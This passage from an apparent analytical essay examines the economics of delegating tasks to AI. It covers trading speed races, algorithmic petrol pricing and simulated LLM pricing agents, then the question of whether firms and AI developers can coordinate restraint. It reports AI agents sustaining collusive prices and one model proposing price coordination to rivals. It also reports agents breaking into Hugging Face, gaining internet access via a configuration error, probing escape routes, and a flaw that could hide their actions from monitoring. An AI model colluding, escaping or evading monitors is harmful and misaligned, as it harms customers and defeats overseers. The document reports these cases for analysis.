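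Speed also helps investors find the best price when shares trade on many exchanges, so more worthwhile trades take place. *Equilibrium fast trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models both this benefit and the losses of those who trade with someone better informed. In the model, each financial institution decides whether to pay for speed by considering what it gains from better prices and earlier information, but ignores the losses it causes others. The institutions therefore invest more in speed than is best for all of them together.

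According to slides on an earlier version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, each new fast trader harms all the others, fast or slow. Under some conditions slow traders are harmed most, so being fast becomes more valuable as more traders are fast. Biais and colleagues show that there can then be two stable outcomes, one with everyone slow and one with everyone fast. Institutions may buy speed only to keep up with each other, which Biais and colleagues call an investment wave. If the institutions would earn more by all staying slow, the game is a stag hunt.

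In the model, the best policy is a single market with a tax on investment in speed, which makes each institution pay for the harm it does to others. Banning fast trading would be worse than letting investors choose between markets with and without it.

### What the races cost

The model doesn't show how large the problem is, and for years nobody could measure it well, because ordinary trading records show who bought an outdated offer but not who tried and failed. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. There were 2.2 billion messages, including those from failed attempts. They counted a race whenever several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment and only some succeeded.

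Traders raced an average of 537 times a day over the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About a fifth of all trading in these shares took place in races. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about 20% of races the winner lost money within a second.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They accepted about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only about 42% of them. On balance, money therefore moved from other traders to these six.

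Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on other trading. That is roughly £50 on a trade of £1 million, for which the average spread was just over £300, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year across share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. The worldwide figure relies heavily on data from one exchange, but it leaves out bonds, currencies and other markets where similar races happen.

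The $5 billion prize is mostly a transfer from slower traders and investors to faster traders, so it does not measure how much society wastes. The waste is what firms spend on microwave links, cables, special hardware and skilled staff to arrive a few millionths of a second earlier, and the study did not measure that spending.

To see why trading firms spend the money anyway, suppose two of them compete for a prize of 10 and a faster connection costs 3.

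| | The rival keeps its old connection | The rival buys a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps its old connection** | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| **The firm buys a faster one** | T = 7 | P = 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma caused entirely by business stealing. Both firms buy and share the same prize as before, but together they have spent 6.

An exchange could end the dilemma by changing how it handles orders. Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so even a tiny lead is decisive. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them together. If this removed the prize, neither firm would have a reason to buy the faster connection. Investors would gain 10, but the two firms together would lose the 4 they still earned from racing, so they would oppose the change despite the net gain of 6. Aquilina and colleagues point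 out that the few firms that profit from races have a strong incentive to keep the present system.

### The gains from automated trading

However, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that algorithms made shares cheaper to trade. They studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange rather than simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading, because algorithms may prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. Until 2003, employees of the exchange updated the best available prices by hand. The exchange then introduced automatic updates for a few companies at a time, which gave algorithms faster information about some shares than about others.

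Spreads narrowed under the new system, especially for large companies. Traders also lost less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues tracked algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages about each share. They found that, over five years, a share was easier to trade when it had more messages.

This can be reconciled with the model by Biais and colleagues, in which fast traders make trading riskier for others, because a firm that posts offers can also use an algorithm to withdraw an outdated offer before anyone takes it. The first algorithms may have protected traders who had previously relied on people, while later ones mostly beat other algorithms. The timing fits this explanation, since Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and their own data are from 2015.

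Both studies can therefore be right. Replacing manual updates with computers made trading cheaper in New York, while racing between computers made it more expensive than it needed to be in London. Delegation tends to look like a harmony game if the question is whether computers should have replaced people, but it looks like a social dilemma if the question is whether the computers should race each other.

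### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

Investors at least shared in the gains from automated trading, but German petrol stations seem to have gained from automated pricing at their customers' expense. AI-based pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to its developers, most stations that bought it let it set prices without human intervention, so they fully delegated a narrow task.

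No register showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer this from how the stations behaved. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, which gave them detailed data. As Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain, the study looked for sudden changes in four habits:

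- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how it responded to the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

The study counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, since a brand's head office can help its stations buy the software for reasons unrelated to any one manager. With this method, the study estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (its selling price minus the wholesale price) by about 15% on average.

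The effect differed widely between markets. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues reports that in areas with two stations, average margins and prices did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant change in their average margin, and their highest prices fell slightly. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too.

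Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to compete. After adoption, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. If a station cuts its price in the morning and its competitor responds the next day, the station gains a day of extra customers. If the competitor responds within minutes, the station gains almost no customers and both earn less per litre, so it has no reason to cut. Quick detection therefore kept prices high here, although it could keep the two insurers careful.

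The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2020 draft by Assad and co-authors put the rise in margins at 28% when both stations adopted, and the 2021 draft put it at 38%. The 2021 draft also identified about 30% of stations as adopters, based on three habits instead of four. But in every version, margins in two-station areas rose only when both adopted. Assad and co-authors could not observe whether competitors had bought the same program. If they had, its supplier might have coordinated their prices, even if the programs learned nothing. Clark and Ershov also caution that the results are specific to Germany, where public price data make competitors unusually easy to watch.

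Using the same letters as for the insurers, a station that adopts the software alone earns about as much as before, so T, R and S are roughly equal, and P is higher than all three. If the software is free, adopting it never hurts a station, so this is a harmony game in the broad sense. If the software costs something, a station gains only if its competitor also adopts it. The game is then a stag hunt with the "cooperate" and "defect" labels swapped, because both stations do best when both delegate fully.

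Drivers are outsiders to this game, like the policyholders in the fifth case of the payoff model. The policyholders lost more than the insurers gained, whereas most of what drivers lose goes to the stations. The total loss to society may therefore be small, mainly the journeys people give up because petrol is too expensive. A study that added up everyone's gains and losses could find little harm, even though every driver who buys petrol pays more.

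### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without first spending a year learning about a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave two simulated firms an AI agent each. The agents set prices 300 times and saw each other's past prices, but could not communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price.

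Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist could. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The high prices resulted partly from the agents' reasoning about price wars. When Fish and colleagues stopped the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding price wars, and restarted the simulation, the agent charged more. In a later version of the study, a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, also set prices above the competitive level.

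Firms in such a market have conflicting interests, as a simulation in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34. Lee's demand formula implies that each firm would earn 0.12 if all four charged 1.50, and that a firm left alone at 2.05 would earn about 0.04. If 1.50 and 2.05 were the only prices available, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma protects customers, who pay more if agents escape it by keeping prices high.

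Whether they escape depends partly on how similar they are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made an agent patient by instructing it to consider profits far into the future.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
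| One patient agent and one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% if the program has stopped learning, 8% if it hasn't |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that high prices may not survive in a market with many different sellers. Lee's results are less reassuring. When all four firms used a small Claude model, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for a small Gemini model and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Firms using GPT-5-nano earned no more than they would have under competition, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

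Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini tended to be more profitable for sellers than each model's behavior on its own would suggest, and markets with Claude tended to be less profitable than that. Only the market with all four models, one per firm, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two employers that share an algorithm could hire better by using different ones, but it is doubtful that two providers are enough to restore price competition.

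In the mixed markets, Gemini usually opened with the highest price, and the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, so the firm that pushed prices up benefited least among the three whose models colluded. A fine for raising the price would therefore miss the firms that profited most from the increase.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied firms selling identical products, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. Most simpler learning programs end up charging little more than cost in this setting. Language models kept prices high when they saw all past prices, including their competitor's, and chose a new price every round. Language models that saw only a summary of their own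 profits, and updated their pricing once every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

Bichler and colleagues also found that such agents often earned more than simpler programs because they adapted faster, although this advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every other price would have earned. A firm may therefore adopt an agent before its competitors do, hoping to beat them, and end up in a market where every firm has an agent and prices are high.

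All of these agents played in simulations, and none could communicate with its competitors. An agent that can communicate may try to coordinate prices directly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business. According to this account, the model proposed common prices to its competitors and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

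There is still little evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently for large public datasets to exist. Delta Air Lines has said that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but this doesn't show how the AI affects them. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That research covers AI pricing in general, and the firms that adopted it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

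### Whose gains count

An AI agent that keeps prices high for its firm has not made an error that the firm must pay for, so customers bear the loss. The firm may not face a legal penalty either. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, because authorities look for communication between competitors. Authorities have more grounds to act if competitors share data. Keppo and colleagues interpret their result on unequal data as support for the American government's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

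The same technology can both produce savings and transfer money from customers to insurers. Suppose AI agents save each of the two insurers 6 by handling claims. The agents also set premiums, and by avoiding price cuts they raise each insurer's income by 8. The next table totals the results in three ways, assuming nobody gives up insurance because of the higher premiums.

| Who counts | Saving on claims | Higher premiums | Total |
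|---|---|---|---|
| The two insurers | +12 | +16 | +28 |
| Their customers | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| Everyone | +12 | 0 | +12 |

This looks like a harmony game if we count only the insurers, but an advocate for the customers would call it exploitation. The combined gain for everyone is 12, all of it from handling claims, so society would gain just as much if the agents handled claims and competition kept premiums down. A regulator could allow agents to handle claims but restrict their use in setting premiums.

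Agreements between delegators need similar care because some would harm customers. If the two trading firms agreed not to buy faster connections, they would save 6 and investors would be no worse off, but if petrol stations agreed not to cut prices, drivers would pay more. An auditor who confirms that both insurers still review claims should therefore not reveal either insurer's planned premiums to the other.

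## Whether delegators can notice the harm and turn back

Two insurers in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain by agreeing to bring back their reviewers, but first they must realise that dropping review has hurt them. Some skeptics of gradual disempowerment accept that delegation could create such a dilemma, but expect people to notice the harm and stop before it becomes serious.

### A few leaders with good advice

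Davidson makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Few people would have to agree, because only a few states lead in AI and governments can regulate the few large AI companies. These leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks a promise can expect the others to stop keeping theirs. Davidson thinks they probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. If researchers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could also help the leaders reach a deal.

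He also thinks they would have time. If an AI system or a small group tries to seize power, people may notice too late, and whoever is seizing power will resist. A gradual loss gives people years to study the problem as it develops, and AI systems that are already fairly well aligned could spend those years improving alignment further. People would also have an extremely strong incentive to prevent the loss if they were all about to lose everything.

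Davidson also imagines a scenario in which this fails, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Hundreds of officials, owners and managers would have to agree. They don't expect to die, so they have less reason to act, and many persuade themselves that nothing valuable is being lost. Old grievances block deals that would help both sides.

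Checking promises is also difficult in this scenario. Before one country can trust that another's AI will keep a commitment, its own AI must inspect the other's training data and code. The second country refuses because it can't be sure that the inspecting AI won't pass on what it learns. Davidson accepts that coordination might be hard, but expects fewer people to hold power than in this scenario, which would make it easier. However, a deal that needs fewer people's agreement can leave out more people's interests, so one among a few dozen leaders would mainly protect those leaders.

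### What it costs to agree

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered a similar objection in an online discussion of the paper. A reader had argued that an AI aligned with one party would help that party avoid such traps. Duvenaud called this a good objection, but replied that competition operates on so many levels that races to the bottom may stay hard to avoid. He thinks the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, "we might be fine", but if it is hard, people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

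This reply implies a limit on what truthful advice can achieve. The insurers in a prisoner's dilemma know every payoff and still drop review, so an adviser that repeated the payoffs would change nothing. The adviser would have to help them make a deal that both would keep.

Duvenaud doesn't rule out that capable AI could help delegators turn back together. He says his view depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, and each has a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to demands that the others must accept. A state with a weaker diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of losing power under it later.

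In the comments on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors added that there is often no obvious way to divide the gains from cooperation. Two insurers that each lose 4 would together gain 8 by restoring review, but one might demand 6 of the 8, and both would keep losing 4 while they argued. The same author thinks some leaders would knowingly let an AI take over their domain after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Davidson replied that such a leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented the leader's interests. If the author is right about people's priorities, noticing the harm won't make these leaders turn back. A third commenter asked why leaders who already appoint bad advisers would choose better AI advisers.

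### How soon a rival sees a breach

Repeated play can hold the insurers to an agreement, but this depends on how quickly each finds out that the other has broken it. The example here is the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff model with T = 1, R = 0, P = −4 and S = −5. Each insurer keeps review until it sees that its rival has dropped review, then drops it for good. Each insurer gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the rivalry will end.

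An insurer that drops review gains 1 per round until its rival notices, and then loses 4 per round. If the rival notices after one round, the total payoff is:

1 − 4δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping review earns 0, which is at least as good if δ is 0.2 or more. If the rival takes n rounds to notice, restraint holds when:

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.2

With a delay of ten rounds, δ must therefore be at least about 0.85. But even when restraint can hold, mutual delegation is also stable, so an insurer needs some confidence that its rival will keep review. The last column of the table gives the minimum probability that the rival keeps review for it to be worth the insurer keeping review at the start, if δ is 0.9 and the only alternative is to drop review for good.

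| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest weight on the next round | Trust needed when the weight is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 47% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.92 | No amount is enough |

Restraint thus requires more patience and more trust when detection is slow. Suppose a round lasts a year, an insurer values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and there is a 10% chance each year that the rivalry ends. The insurer then gives next year's profit a weight of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), and restraint can hold if the rival detects a breach within seven years. But the decision-maker may be a manager who has an even chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens to the firm afterwards. That halves the weight to about 0.41, so the rival would have to detect a breach within a year.

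Davidson's point about strong incentives also follows from the condition. If each firm lost 99 instead of 4 from mutual delegation, a weight of 0.01 would be enough with immediate detection, and about 0.63 with a delay of ten rounds. False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. If each round carries a 5% chance that one insurer wrongly concludes that the other has dropped review, restraint has a 64% chance of collapsing within 20 rounds. A more forgiving rule would survive such mistakes but would punish real breaches less.

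Whether the firms need enforcement or reassurance depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a credible audit of both firms may be enough reassurance. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't remove the gain from dropping review, so the firms need a penalty or the threat of retaliation. When retaliation is fast enough, the repeated game becomes a stag hunt, and the firms need reassurance that both intend to keep review.

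### When the harm itself is slow

The insurers may know that both have dropped review without knowing that this is hurting them. Results may look excellent in the first year, because the agents handle ordinary claims well and experienced managers still recognise the unusual ones. After those managers retire, an insurer may have nobody who can tell whether the agents decided a difficult claim correctly. Oversight can also weaken unnoticed, because an employee who has approved thousands of correct decisions may stop reading them while the insurer's records still show that a person approved each one.

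Dropping review also removes the evidence that dropping it was a mistake. Reviewers record the errors they catch, so when they leave, recorded errors fall even if actual errors rise. An insurer could avoid this by keeping a few people to check a random sample of claims, which would also keep their skills in use.

If the harm arrives late, the firms may not think they face a dilemma. Suppose dropping review saves each insurer 6 immediately but costs it 10 after ten rounds. If an insurer weights each round at 0.9 times the one before, it values that future cost at about 3.5, so mutual delegation looks like a gain of 2.5 instead of a loss of 4. The firms then believe they are in a deadlock game, where both prefer mutual delegation to mutual review, so they see nothing to negotiate about. They would regard mutual delegation as a loss only if the weight were above 0.95.

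By the time delegators change their minds, turning back may be too expensive. Returning to mutual restraint would save each firm 4 per round, which is worth 20 in total at a weight of 0.8. If finding and training new reviewers cost each firm 25, neither would do it, although both might wish they had never dropped review. In Hila's account of lock-in, users also gradually lose the ability to judge what AI produces. Davidson's truthful advisers would help most here because they could predict such losses before anyone felt them, but only if somebody asked them early, while delegation still seemed to be going well.

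### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have noticed a problem and corrected it without waiting for their rivals. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. In 2021 the American property company Zillow closed its house-buying business, which had relied on algorithms to set prices, after paying more for many houses than it expected to recover.

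Both companies bore much of the harm themselves, through worse service that could drive customers away or through losses in their own accounts. They turned back when they learned more about that harm, so these cases look more like mistaken expectations than a prisoner's dilemma. The cases support the skeptical view for failures that delegators can see and that harm them.

Klarna's correction was only partial, since its AI assistant continued to answer most customers' questions. Private interest alone also doesn't explain every reversal. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of a new AI voice system. It reversed the decision in August, after the employees' union had disputed its claim that the system was reducing calls and had taken the case to a tribunal.

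We also learn little from reversals about harm that nobody reports, such as wrongly refused claims, because a firm that loses nothing from such harm won't reverse its decision to delegate.

### Companies that paused alone

AI companies have also held back without an agreement, although most of these cases concern developing AI rather than delegating to it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September it stopped training its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI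 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI did all this while its competitors could continue, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint by one company impossible. But both pauses followed incidents that exposed OpenAI to investigation or embarrassment, so stopping may have been best for OpenAI whatever its rivals did. If so, private interest can produce restraint after a visible failure, though it remains unclear whether OpenAI would have given up anything for the sake of others.

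The pauses also show how much a developer can miss. During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

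Anthropic gave a different reason for its delay. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company that was three months ahead would lose half its lead. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the delay.

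This would be better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses if outsiders could check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic kept releasing new versions of its products. The article accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a pause that rivals can't observe does little to reassure them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, reports that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. All four came before Amodei's announcement, so they show that Google was not slowing down, but not how it responds when a rival does.

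Amodei thinks good practices can spread without an agreement. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, a company gains something by being careful alone, so S is higher than pessimists assume. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sets this example by taking part in the race to build superintelligent AI, which encourages others to race as well.

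One of Anthropic's measures limits its own delegation to AI. The company already delegates much of its work to its AI model, Claude, which writes more than 80% of the code added to its systems. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Here a delegator holds back because it fears what its AI might do if it helped to build its own successors. However, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and an insurer has no similar reason to hold back its claims agents.

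### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

The companies' statements suggest they think they are in a dilemma. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its pace. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

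By the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for such rules, because it does better if everyone holds back than if nobody does, but loses out if it holds back alone.

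A company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors might also ask for rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. On his account, the rules would be a form of business stealing. The two motives can coexist, and we can't tell them apart from public statements. A better test would be whether the companies supported rules that cost them more than they cost their competitors. Version 3.0 is also ambiguous, since a company that merely wanted fewer restrictions could have dropped the promise too.

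The attempt to coordinate has already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work, but object to an agreement because it would give subscribers less for their money.

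The law appears to permit some kinds of cooperation between competitors more readily than others. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports the law firm Vinson & Elkins's view that competitors may test safety together or share information about threats, but that an agreement to slow innovation is much harder to defend because it resembles a pact between rivals to produce less. The voluntary safety accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September gave them no immunity, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

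Customers could bring a similar claim against two insurers that agreed to keep their reviewers, arguing that the firms had conspired to offer a slower and more expensive service. If a regulator required both insurers to keep their reviewers, they would have the same protection against each other without having to make a deal.
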